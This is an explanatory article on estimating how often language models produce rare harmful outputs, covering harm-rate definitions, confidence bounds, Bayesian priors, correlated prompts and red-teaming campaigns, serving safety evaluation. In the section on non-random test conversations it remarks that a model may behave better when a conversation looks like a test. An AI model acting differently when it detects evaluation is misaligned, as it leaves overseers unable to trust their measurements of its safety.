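# Estimating the Probability of Rare Harmful Outputs from Language Models

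## What is being estimated, and why scale matters

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal one time and dangerous instructions another. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, which makes harmful answers much less frequent but seldom brings their probability to zero. So before release, developers and outside evaluators test the model on a benchmark, which is a fixed list of prompts, or have people and other models attack it, which is called red-teaming. Estimating the probability of rare harmful outputs means using the results of such tests to infer how often the model will produce them in ordinary use.

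The difficulty is that evaluations cover far fewer queries than deployment does. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put the typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day. A thousand-prompt test is about a millionth of one day's use. Traffic has remained high since, with OpenAI counting more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

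### The five parts of a harm rate

The harm rate is the probability that one randomly drawn conversation (or one response) contains a harmful output. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that this rate is not a property of the model, because a tester can change it by eliciting, sampling or scoring outputs differently, without changing the model. Before the rate means anything, a tester has to fix the model and its sampling settings, the input distribution, the number of turns, the judge and the unit of counting.

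The sampling settings include temperature, which controls how often the model departs from its most likely next token. For one prompt, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) reports no harmful responses at temperature 0.7 and four at temperature 1.0. Filters and other safeguards around the model also affect the probability of a harmful output.

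The input distribution is the probability distribution that prompts or conversations are drawn from. It might be last month's real traffic, a benchmark, or the output of an attacker's prompt generator, and each will give a different rate of harmful outputs. Rewording a prompt can also change the rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword harmful requests without any attempt at trickery. For one hate-speech prompt, they estimated that Microsoft's model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, while for the worst of 25 rewordings the estimate was 19%.

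Longer conversations give the model more chances to fail. They also complicate the estimate, because what a user writes next depends on the model's last answer. An input distribution for whole conversations must therefore account for how users reply. Angell and colleagues suggest a user simulator, a program that writes the next user message from the conversation so far.

The judge is the person, program or model that labels an output harmful or harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from the standard it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a written policy. The evaluator wants to know the rate of harmful outputs under that standard but measures the rate under the judge. When Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automated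 judges to the same 520 responses from the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the harm rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's labels gave 5.0%. Some of this variation is error and some is disagreement over what to count. The definition alone can more than triple the estimate. From one set of outputs of Google's small model Gemma 3N, Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, projects 5,361 incidents per 100,000 uses if only harmful content counts, and 19,504 if every failure to refuse counts as well.

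The unit of counting causes the most confusion. The same model can have several correct harm rates, depending on what is counted. Suppose each response has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others. A tester who counts responses reports a harm rate of 0.1%. A tester who counts conversations of twenty responses each reports 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. A tester who samples each prompt 1,000 times, and marks the prompt as failed if any response is harmful, reports about 63%.

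Published figures do not always make clear whether a rate is per prompt or per response. In Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur discusses, four of 328 prompts (1.2%) produced a response worse than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many were bad. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts produced between 4 and 20 bad responses, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response. The exact count is needed to support a claim about deployment, because users receive individual responses.

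Measuring two methods in different units can also make them appear to differ. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safety training) with success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% was based on the most harmful-looking of 392 responses to each prompt, and the 31% on a single response. If a prompt produces a harmful response 1% of the time, the probability of at least one harmful response in 392 tries is 98%, so the higher rate may have little to do with the technique.

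### Which prompt arrives, and which response the model samples

Chance enters twice in each use of a model. A prompt arrives from the input distribution, and the model then samples one of its many possible responses. Angell and colleagues call the probability attached to the sampling step the query risk: for a fixed prompt x, the query risk q(x) is the probability that one random response to x is harmful. Jones and colleagues use the name elicitation probability for the same thing. If D is the input distribution, the harm rate per response is the average of the query risk over D:

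p = E[q(x)], with x drawn from D.

Two models with the same average harm rate can differ greatly in how their risk is spread across prompts. Suppose every prompt to model A has a query risk of one in 10,000, while model B always answers one prompt in 10,000 harmfully and the rest safely. Both have a harm rate of one in 10,000. Now suppose a tester picks 100 prompts at random and samples 10,000 responses to each, for a total of a million responses. The tester will find about 100 harmful outputs from model A, but in 99 tests out of 100 will find none from model B, because the 100 prompts will almost always miss the ones it answers harmfully. If the tester instead sampled one response to each of a million different prompts, either model would produce about 100 harmful outputs.

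The statistics of evaluation express this as a split of the variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes data variance, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction variance, which comes from the model's sampling; *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) had made the same division a year earlier. For a test with N random prompts and K responses to each, the variance of the estimated harm rate is

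( Var[q(x)] + E[q(x)(1 − q(x))] / K ) / N.

Sampling more responses per prompt (a larger K) reduces only the prediction variance, while using more prompts reduces both the prediction variance and the data variance. Model B already has zero prediction variance, so resampling the same prompts doesn't improve the estimate. Model A has zero data variance, so repeatedly sampling a single prompt is enough. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases, and nobody knows where before running the test.

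### The arithmetic of scale

Let p be the harm rate per use. One use passes without harm with probability 1 − p, and if the uses are independent, N of them all pass without harm with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one harmful output in N uses is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The expected number of harmful outputs is N × p. For a harm rate of one in a million, the two quantities are as follows.

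| Number of uses | Expected harmful outputs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

A test of 1,000 prompts would thus miss this failure 999 times in 1,000, and a billion uses would produce it about a thousand times. Much larger tests can also miss rare failures. For *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll scored about 100,000 responses per model. One bad response in a sample that size is a rate of 0.001%, but the true rate must be about 0.003%, or three expected cases, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

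The two right-hand columns are easy to confuse. Angell and colleagues do so in a footnote, where they calculate that a million daily queries, each with a one-in-a-million risk, give an expected count of one harmful output, and then equate this with the chance of at least one. The product N × p approximates that chance well only when the product is well below one. When it equals one, as in the footnote, the chance is 63%.

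Broadwater, who uses the product to project incidents from test results, lists independence among its assumptions. The expected count requires only a stable average rate, but the formula for the probability of at least one failure does require independence. If a working jailbreak spreads on a forum and thousands of people use it on the same afternoon, harmful outputs will cluster. The long-run total may be no higher than under independence, but more days will have few or no harmful outputs and some will have very many.

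### The average rate and the worst query

For harm that ordinary users stumble upon, the average rate gives the expected number of cases. It is a poor guide to what a determined person can get, since that person will look for the prompt with the highest query risk and then repeat it. Jones and colleagues accordingly define the worst-query risk, the largest q(x) among n queries, and keep it apart from the aggregate risk, the chance that one response to each of the n queries includes at least one failure:

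1 − (1 − q(x₁)) × (1 − q(x₂)) × … × (1 − q(xₙ)).

Averaged over independent random draws of the queries, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so it can be computed from the harm rate. The harm rate alone does not determine the worst-query risk. After 10,000 random queries, model A's worst-query risk is still one in 10,000, while model B's has a 63% chance of being 100%.

In an experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, the spread of risk across prompts changed while the average stayed nearly the same. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 settings, using two chat models from Meta's Llama 2 family. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% under almost all settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose with the temperature. A higher temperature lowered the query risk of many prompts but raised that of others from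 almost zero to a small value, and a small risk adds up quickly over repeated tries. Repetition had a similar effect in Angell and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.1-8B, where the share of harmful prompts with at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% with a single response to 74% with 10,000.

The right number to estimate depends on the harm. A company worried about rude replies can use the average probability of a harmful output across queries. But if one complete answer to one malicious person could cause a catastrophe, the average over a billion mostly innocent queries is nearly irrelevant.

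### Estimates, bounds and forecasts

Four kinds of result are called "the probability of harm", and they support different claims. A point estimate is a single best guess, such as the 1.2% of prompts for Claude 2. On its own, it doesn't show how far off it may be, since 4 prompts in 328 and 4,000 in 328,000 give the same estimate.

A confidence bound adds a limit on the true rate that allows for chance in the sample. For the 4 prompts in 328, Kaur gives a 95% interval, with a lower bound of 0.33% and an upper bound of 3.09%. If the true rate were 3.09%, a test of 328 prompts would turn up four or fewer flagged prompts only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.33%, the test would turn up four or more only 2.5% of the time. The 95% means that if many testers each drew 328 fresh prompts from the same distribution and computed the interval this way, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the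 true rate.

This does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, which would require an assumption about how likely the various rates were before the test. The interval also doesn't account for a judge that mislabels outputs, or for real users who write different prompts. The 95% confidence level applies to only one test at a time. If a laboratory computes a 95% bound for each of twenty independent harm categories, the chance that at least one bound is false may be as high as 64%. If a tester keeps sampling until the bound looks good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

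Nazeri and colleagues obtain an exact lower bound on the risk for a single fixed prompt. The model assigns a probability to each token, so anyone with access to those probabilities can multiply them to get the probability of a complete response. If a search finds three different harmful responses with probabilities of 2, 1 and 0.5 in ten million, the query risk is at least 3.5 in ten million, however the search found them. This bound has no sampling error, though the judge may still be wrong. (Statisticians also call the interval in the Claude 2 example "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution without approximation, but it is still a confidence interval and can miss the true value.) A lower bound of this sort can prove that a model is at least that dangerous, but not that it is safe, because the search may have missed other harmful responses.

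To forecast beyond the range of their data, Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the highest query risks in a small test to the higher ones they expect among many more queries. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* likens this to guessing the temperature deep in a lake from readings near the surface. Such forecasts rely on a regular pattern and a record of past success. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 fell within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is useful for planning, but a forecast of one in a thousand for the worst query could still mean a true risk of one in a hundred, and the error was even larger in the other 14% of cases.

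## What a test with no observed failures shows

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random from the input distribution, samples one response to each, and finds nothing harmful. The point estimate of the harm rate is zero, but a model that fails on average once in 2,000 responses would pass the same test 61% of the time. It is more useful to report an upper bound, the highest harm rate that is still plausible given the result. The calculations below assume independent random draws and a judge that makes no mistakes. Correlated prompts or missed harms can make the true rate much higher than the bound.

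If the harm rate is p, all n draws come out harmless with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The upper bound u is the rate at which this probability has fallen to a small value α, the error that the tester is willing to accept:

(1 − u)^n = α, so u = 1 − α^(1/n).

At 95% confidence (α = 0.05), 1,000 draws with no failures give an upper bound of 0.30% on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 draws would be less than 5%.

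For large n the formula is close to −ln(α)/n. Since ln(0.05) is −2.996, the 95% bound is about 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It slightly overestimates the bound, giving 6% for 50 draws when the exact bound is 5.8%. The numerator is 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. For the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval it is 3.7, because half of the permitted error is reserved for the lower end. A published bound is hard to interpret unless the publisher states the confidence level and whether the bound is one-sided or part of a two-sided interval.

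*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for automated AI evaluation, reports that none of the 20 components in a control group set off a false signal. The paper gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 13.9% on the false-signal rate, which is below the 20% tolerance fixed beforehand. A true rate of one in eight would still be consistent with seeing no false signals in 20 trials.

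### After one or more failures

The same reasoning extends to any number of failures. If a test finds k failures in n draws, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability α. Statisticians call it the Clopper-Pearson bound, and it solves

Σ C(n, i) × u^i × (1 − u)^(n−i) = α, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of n. With k = 0 only the term (1 − u)^n remains. With k = 1 the equation is (1 − u)^n + n × u × (1 − u)^(n−1) = α, and its solution at 95% confidence is about 4.7/n. The numerator is 6.3 for two failures, 7.8 for three and 10.5 for five. The table gives one-sided 95% bounds, rounded to three figures.

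| Draws | No failures | One failure | Five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 5 |
| 100 | 1 in 34 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 10 |
| 520 | 1 in 174 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 50 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 334 | 1 in 211 | 1 in 95 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,340 | 1 in 2,110 | 1 in 951 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,400 | 1 in 21,100 | 1 in 9,510 |
| 1 million | 1 in 334,000 | 1 in 211,000 | 1 in 95,100 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 632,000 | 1 in 285,000 |

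A first failure raises the bound by only 58%, so the difference between no failures and one is smaller than it looks. The sample size matters much more. One failure in 10,000 draws gives a far lower bound than no failures in 1,000. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses the same formula at 90% confidence and gives bounds of 0.8% for no failures in 300 draws and 5.1% for ten failures in 300.

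### Which interval to use

The confidence interval in most textbooks uses a normal approximation and is the observed rate r plus or minus 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). When r is zero, the square root is also zero, so the interval contains only zero. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the test results many times, also contain only zero, because resampling a thousand harmless responses can never produce a harmful one.

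In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often such intervals contain the true value. They drew true success rates uniformly between 0 and 100%, simulated test results with 3 to 100 questions, and computed each type of interval. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a corrected normal approximation that doesn't shrink to zero width when no failures are observed. They consider Clopper-Pearson too wide in practice.

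Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, repeated the exercise for the software package evalstats, using small samples and twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98%. Wilson intervals contained the true rate 95.3% of the time on average and 90.8% in the worst setting. The corresponding figures were 97.6% and 95.0% for Clopper-Pearson intervals, and 82.6% and 16.6% for normal intervals. Arawjo also recommends Wilson intervals.

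This advice is sensible for ordinary benchmark scores but works poorly for rare harms. In both studies, intervals score well largely by being right on average across a wide range of rates, while a safety claim depends on the upper bound at rates close to zero, far below Arawjo's minimum of 2%. After 1,000 draws with no observed failures, the methods give the following one-sided 95% upper bounds.

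| Method | Upper bound | Chance of a clean test if the true rate equals the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.299% | 5.0% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.299% | 5.0% |
| Wilson | 0.270% | 6.7% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0.192% | 14.7% |
| Normal approximation | 0% | 100% |

(A prior is an assumption about how likely the various rates were before the test. The uniform prior treats all rates as equally likely, and the Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 100%.)

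When a test of n draws finds no failures, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is 1 − α^(1/n), and no smaller bound keeps the 95% guarantee for every harm rate. Suppose another method gives a smaller upper bound after the same result, and the true rate lies between the two bounds. The model then has a more than 5% chance of producing no failures, and the smaller bound is wrong whenever that happens, so the other method's 95% guarantee fails for those harm rates.

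### False clean results and the size of a test

Before a test begins, (1 − p)^n also gives the chance that a model with an unacceptable harm rate p will pass. Kaur calculates this chance for public benchmarks. A model that fails once in 1,000 responses would pass AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, 59.4% of the time, and StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73.1% of the time. Kaur assumes the harm rate, so these percentages depend only on the number of prompts, not their quality.

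| True harm rate | Clean with 520 prompts | Clean with 2,100 | Clean with 10,000 | Prompts needed to keep false clean results below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

The last column reverses the rule of three. To exclude a harm rate of p, a tester needs about 3/p samples, none of them harmful. The largest suite that Kaur reviews has 2,100 questions, so these suites can exclude a harm rate of 1% but not rates much lower.

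A model with this harm rate has a 59.4% chance of passing the test. The probability that a model has this harm rate, given that it passed, also depends on how common models with this rate are.

A test that allows no failures can also reject good models. A model with a harm rate of one in 1,000 will fail a 299-prompt test 26% of the time, although its rate is a tenth of the 1% that the test is meant to exclude. A developer can reduce this risk by planning a larger test that allows one failure. With 473 prompts and one allowed failure, a model with a 1% harm rate still passes less than 5% of the time, and the good model fails only 8% of the time.

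Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the harm rate of one. The power of a comparison is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. To detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power, Kaur calculates that a tester needs 3,679 prompts per model, or 4,670 if the test must also be able to detect a rise. With AdvBench's 520 prompts the power is 22.6%. The standard formula for the one-sided test is

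n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two harm rates and the constants correspond to 5% error and 80% power. For a halving of a small rate p₁ this comes to about 37/p₁, twelve times the sample that a clean test needs to exclude the same rate. Showing that a new model has halved a harm rate of one in 1,000 would take about 37,000 prompts per model. So when a developer reports zero failures for the new model and one for the old, both out of 520, the result is almost no evidence of improvement.

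### How far a clean result should change anyone's mind

Kaur approaches the same data through the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two rival hypotheses. Let the worse hypothesis be a harm rate of p and the better one a rate of r × p, where r is below one. For n clean draws the ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − r × p)]^n.

The odds of the worse hypothesis after the test are its odds before the test multiplied by this ratio. With 520 prompts and failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should lower the probability of the worse one from 50% to 44%. One failure in the same test would have been stronger evidence than a clean result, giving a ratio of 1.54 and raising the probability of the worse hypothesis to 61%.

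Kaur finds the reverse at higher harm rates. With 520 prompts and r = 0.5, a clean result moves the odds more than a result with a single failure does whenever the worse rate is above about 0.133%. When harm is common enough that a bad model should have failed several times, seeing no failures is surprising. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result favours the better hypothesis by a factor of 13.7.

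Only when the worse rate is between 0.133% (the crossing point) and 0.267% (twice that) does a single failure count against the model while a clean result counts more strongly in its favour. Above 0.267%, a single failure also favours the better hypothesis, because a model at the worse rate would have been expected to fail more often. For the pair 1% and 0.5%, one failure in 520 shifts the odds towards the better hypothesis by a factor of 6.8, and a clean result shifts them in the same direction by a factor of 13.7.

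Even under the better hypothesis in these examples, the harm rate is half that under the worse one and may be unacceptable. A test with no failures gives almost no evidence about whether the model can produce a certain output at all, but one reproduced failure almost settles that question. Kaur puts the likelihood ratio for a reproduced failure at 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the testing procedure reports a failure that isn't real.

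The shift in odds needed to justify release depends on the stakes. In Kaur's decision rule, releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as a needless delay, and O is the odds that the model is unsafe before the test. Release is justified only when the likelihood ratio is at most 1/(L × O). With even odds and L = 100, the test must lower the odds at least a hundredfold. With r = 0.5, this takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

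From the same formula Kaur derives what the paper calls an impossibility theorem: below a certain harm rate, no clean test within a given budget can shift the odds by a required factor. If the budget is N draws and the likelihood ratio must fall to τ, the boundary is about

−ln(τ) / (N × (1 − r)).

Kaur's main example assumes a budget of 100,000 draws, a rival with half the harm rate and a required shift of two, which puts the boundary at 1.4 in 100,000, or one in 72,000. The boundary changes with these assumptions.

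| Rate under the better hypothesis | Required shift in the odds | Budget | Lowest harm rate for which a clean test is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the worse rate | 2 times | 100,000 | 1 in 72,000 |
| Nine-tenths of the worse rate | 2 times | 100,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Zero | 2 times | 100,000 | 1 in 144,000 |
| Half the worse rate | 20 times | 100,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| Zero | 20 times | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
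| Half the worse rate | 2 times | 3 million | 1 in 2.2 million |

Choosing a more favourable rival hypothesis can lower Kaur's boundary by at most a factor of two, because the better hypothesis cannot have a harm rate below zero. A less favourable rival can raise the boundary without limit, because two nearly equal rates are hard to tell apart at any sample size. The boundary is also inversely proportional to the number of draws, so thirty times as many draws lower it thirtyfold. A budget of 100,000 draws is not a natural upper limit, since Sheahan and Carroll scored about that many responses per model in a single study.

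When the rival's failure rate is zero and the required shift is 20, the formula reduces to 3/N, the rule of three. The theorem is best read as that rule multiplied by 1/(1 − r), which accounts for the difficulty of distinguishing the model from a rival that also fails sometimes. It shows that slightly larger benchmarks won't settle whether a catastrophic output has a probability of one in ten million. But what a test can't establish depends on how many draws the budget allows, and the theorem covers only independent draws in which the harm occurs at its natural rate. Kaur accepts that a method that needs fewer draws for rare harms would change this limit.

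### How the prior decides a Bayesian answer

A confidence bound does not give the probability that a model is safe. Bayes' theorem does, provided that someone supplies a prior. With a uniform prior, n clean draws lead to a posterior distribution (the updated probabilities of the various harm rates) with density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The chance that the next N uses will also be harmless is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution:

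Suppose a test of n outputs finds no failures, and each output fails independently with the same unknown probability p. If all values of p from 0 to 1 were considered equally likely before the test, the probability density of p after the test is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The probability that the next N outputs also contain no failures is then ∫ (n + 1)(1 − p)^n (1 − p)^N dp = (n + 1) / (n + N + 1), with p running from 0 to 1.

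After 1,000 clean draws, the chance that the next 1,000 uses are also clean is 50%, and the chance for the next million is 0.1%. To be 95% sure of a million harmless uses, the tester would need about 19 million clean draws. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the chance that the next single use is clean after n clean draws as (n + 1)/(n + 2). They also give a version for continuous operation, in which a program that has run for some period without failure has a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failure.

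Before any test, the uniform prior puts a 99% probability on a harm rate above 1%, which is implausible for a model trained to refuse, so the prior is less neutral than it sounds. Suppose another analyst gives a 50% probability to a harm rate of exactly zero and spreads the rest uniformly. After the same 1,000 draws with no harmful output, this analyst's probability of a zero rate rises to 99.9%. The chance of a million uses without a harmful output is then also 99.9%, compared with 0.1% under the uniform prior.

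More careful arithmetic cannot settle this disagreement, because the test barely distinguishes a very low harm rate from zero. A model with a harm rate of one in a million passes a 1,000-prompt test 99.9% of the time, and a model with a rate of zero always passes. The posterior therefore keeps almost the same relative weights that the prior gave these two rates. With dozens of failures, the prior would matter much less. Bowyer and colleagues use uniform priors so that the data determine the error bars, and they warn that an informative prior can be arbitrary. But when a test has no failures, the long-run forecast depends on a uniform prior as much as it would on any other.

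Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a short test can support a strong claim only if the observer already believed something almost as strong. In their example, an observer wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failure, but is willing to test it for only 1,000. In a simple version of their model, the observer must believe before the test that the program has an even chance of running for 999,000 hours without failure. A test with no failures raises that figure by only 1,000 hours. The prior belief therefore needs its own evidence, because it provides nearly all of the assurance.

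Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an expected 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that testers can run much faster than users do. If a program receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. This exception does not cover widely used language models, which users run far more than testers can. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, so confidence in the repaired program requires another long run without failure. The same is true of a model retrained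 after a failed test.

### Many categories and early stopping

Developers usually test for many kinds of harm at once, and each extra 95% bound adds another chance of error. The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of categories and works whether or not they are independent. With twenty categories, each bound uses α = 0.0025. Since −ln(0.0025) is 5.99, the bound for a category with no observed failures is about 6/n instead of 3/n. Arawjo prefers the slightly less strict Šidák correction when comparing many models, but for twenty categories with no failures it only lowers the numerator from 5.99 to 5.97.

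Here n is the number of draws in each category, and splitting the draws among categories raises the bound more than the correction does. A benchmark of 2,000 prompts split evenly into twenty categories has 100 in each, so a category with no failures has a corrected bound of 5.8%. The pooled bound for all 2,000 prompts with no failures is 0.15%, but it applies to the average over categories, and one category could be far worse. Testers can avoid the correction if they commit in advance to making a claim only when all twenty categories have no failures. The uncorrected bound of 3/n then holds for every category, because the claim can be false only if every category with a rate above 3/n shows no failures, which has at most a 5% chance.

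Stopping when the result looks good is a subtler error. Suppose a tester wants to show that the harm rate is below 1% and plans 299 prompts. One response turns out harmful, so the tester continues to 473 prompts, where a single failure would also give a bound below 1%. A model with a harm rate of exactly 1% would pass either plan alone less than 5% of the time, but it passes the two together 7.6% of the time, because it can fail the first and still pass the second. Waiting for 299 harmless responses in a row is worse, because a model with a 1% harm rate will eventually produce them, after about 1,900 responses on average.

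The tester who must look at results along the way can schedule the looks and divide α among them. With five scheduled looks at 1% each, the bound after a clean result is 4.6/n. For stopping at any moment, statisticians use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds, one after each draw, with at most a 5% chance that any of them is ever wrong. One construction takes the probability of the results so far, averaged over all possible harm rates, and divides it by their probability at one particular rate p. If p is the true rate, this ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs, a result known as Ville's inequality. The tester can therefore rule out every rate for which the ratio has reached 20. With equal weight on all rates, the bound after n clean draws is

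1 − (α / (n + 1))^(1/n), or about (3 + ln(n + 1)) / n at 95% confidence.

After 1,000 clean draws, this gives an upper bound of 0.99%, more than three times the 0.30% from a test whose size is fixed in advance. A tester who expects a clean run can lower this bound by putting half of the weight on a harm rate of zero before the test begins. The bound after a clean run is then about 3.7/n, but one failure in 1,000 draws raises it to 1.3%, compared with 0.47% for a fixed-size test.

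## When test conversations are not random draws from real use

A confidence bound such as the rule of three holds when the test conversations are independent random draws from the input distribution the claim is about. Benchmarks and red-teaming rarely meet that condition. Benchmark designers write groups of similar prompts, attackers choose each message based on the last reply, and neither group tries to imitate ordinary users. A model may also behave better when a conversation looks like a test.

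### Related prompts and repeated responses

Benchmark authors often start from a modest number of templates and paraphrase each one many times. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the others, so the twenty-fifth paraphrase adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. For prompts in families of m, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

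where ρ (rho), the intra-cluster correlation, is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same family. It is zero if the outcome for one prompt reveals nothing about the others, and one if the whole family always passes or fails together. The formula comes from the variance of a sum. Each outcome contributes its own variance, plus ρ times that variance for each of the m − 1 other outcomes in its family. Dividing the number of prompts n by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

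With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4 and the effective sample size is about 0.29n. A benchmark of 1,000 prompts in 40 such families therefore measures the harm rate about as precisely as 294 independent prompts would. Adding paraphrases to the same families helps little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of families divided by ρ, which is 400 here. Doubling the number of families while keeping 25 prompts in each doubles the effective sample size.

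If all 1,000 prompts come out clean, putting 294 into the rule of three raises the upper bound from 0.30% to about 1.0%. Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide, since the design effect describes variance and not the chance of seeing no failures. The more careful method is a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution with average p. The chance that all m prompts in a family come out harmless is then

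Π (b + j) / (a + b + j), multiplied over j from 0 to m − 1,

with a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. For 40 families of 25 with ρ = 0.1, the upper bound is 0.61%, twice the bound for independent prompts. With ρ = 0.5 it is 2.0%. A test with no failures can't show which value of ρ is right, because identical outcomes contain no variation from which to estimate a correlation. The tester has to take ρ from somewhere else, such as an earlier model that failed more often.

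Repeated responses to one prompt also form a family. In terms of the query risk q(x), their correlation is

ρ = Var[q(x)] / (p(1 − p)).

This is zero when every prompt has the same query risk, and one when the model always fails on some prompts and never on the rest. Real models can be nearer to the second case. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) sampled 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts from four small open models, using four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Llama 3.1 8B refused 79% of the time, and 27% of its prompts received more than one label. If its responses had been independent of the prompt, about 99% would have.

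Larsen instead concludes from the same data that one response is not enough to classify a prompt. For Llama, a single response agreed with the verdict from all 20 only 92.5% of the time. Both conclusions hold, because resampling a prompt helps measure that prompt's risk but reveals little about prompts outside the test. The correlation also varies by type of harm. For 89% of copyright-related prompts, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts varied that much.

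Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 gives a rate per prompt (four of 328) but not how many of the five responses sampled for each prompt were bad. Kaur notes that the card does describe the correlation between responses to the same prompt in words, reporting that about half of the responses sampled for one flagged prompt were bad.

To bound the rate per response, a reader needs the number of bad responses for each prompt, or at least ρ. The total number of bad responses, had it been published, would not have been enough. Suppose it had been 20. An analyst who treated all 1,640 responses as independent would compute a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 1.9%. But if 20 bad responses came from four flagged prompts, all five responses to each of those prompts were bad. The test is then only as informative as four failures in 328 draws, so the right interval is the wider per-prompt one, 0.33%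 to 3.09%.

Developers have seldom published such details. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numerator and denominator of a harm rate. None of the disclosures gave the information about correlation needed to interpret such a rate. Some newer disclosures give counts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, lists 34 serious flags in 54,218 replayed coding tasks, but readers would still need to know how many tasks came from the same projects.

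### A red-teaming campaign is one trial

When an attacker sends a hundred messages, choosing each one after reading the last reply, those messages are not random draws. If the attacker's basic idea doesn't work on this model, all hundred may fail for the same reason. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial starts again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. If a developer runs five campaigns of 100 messages each and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next campaign succeeds is 45%. Treating all 500 messages as separate trials would instead give an upper bound of 0.6% per message.

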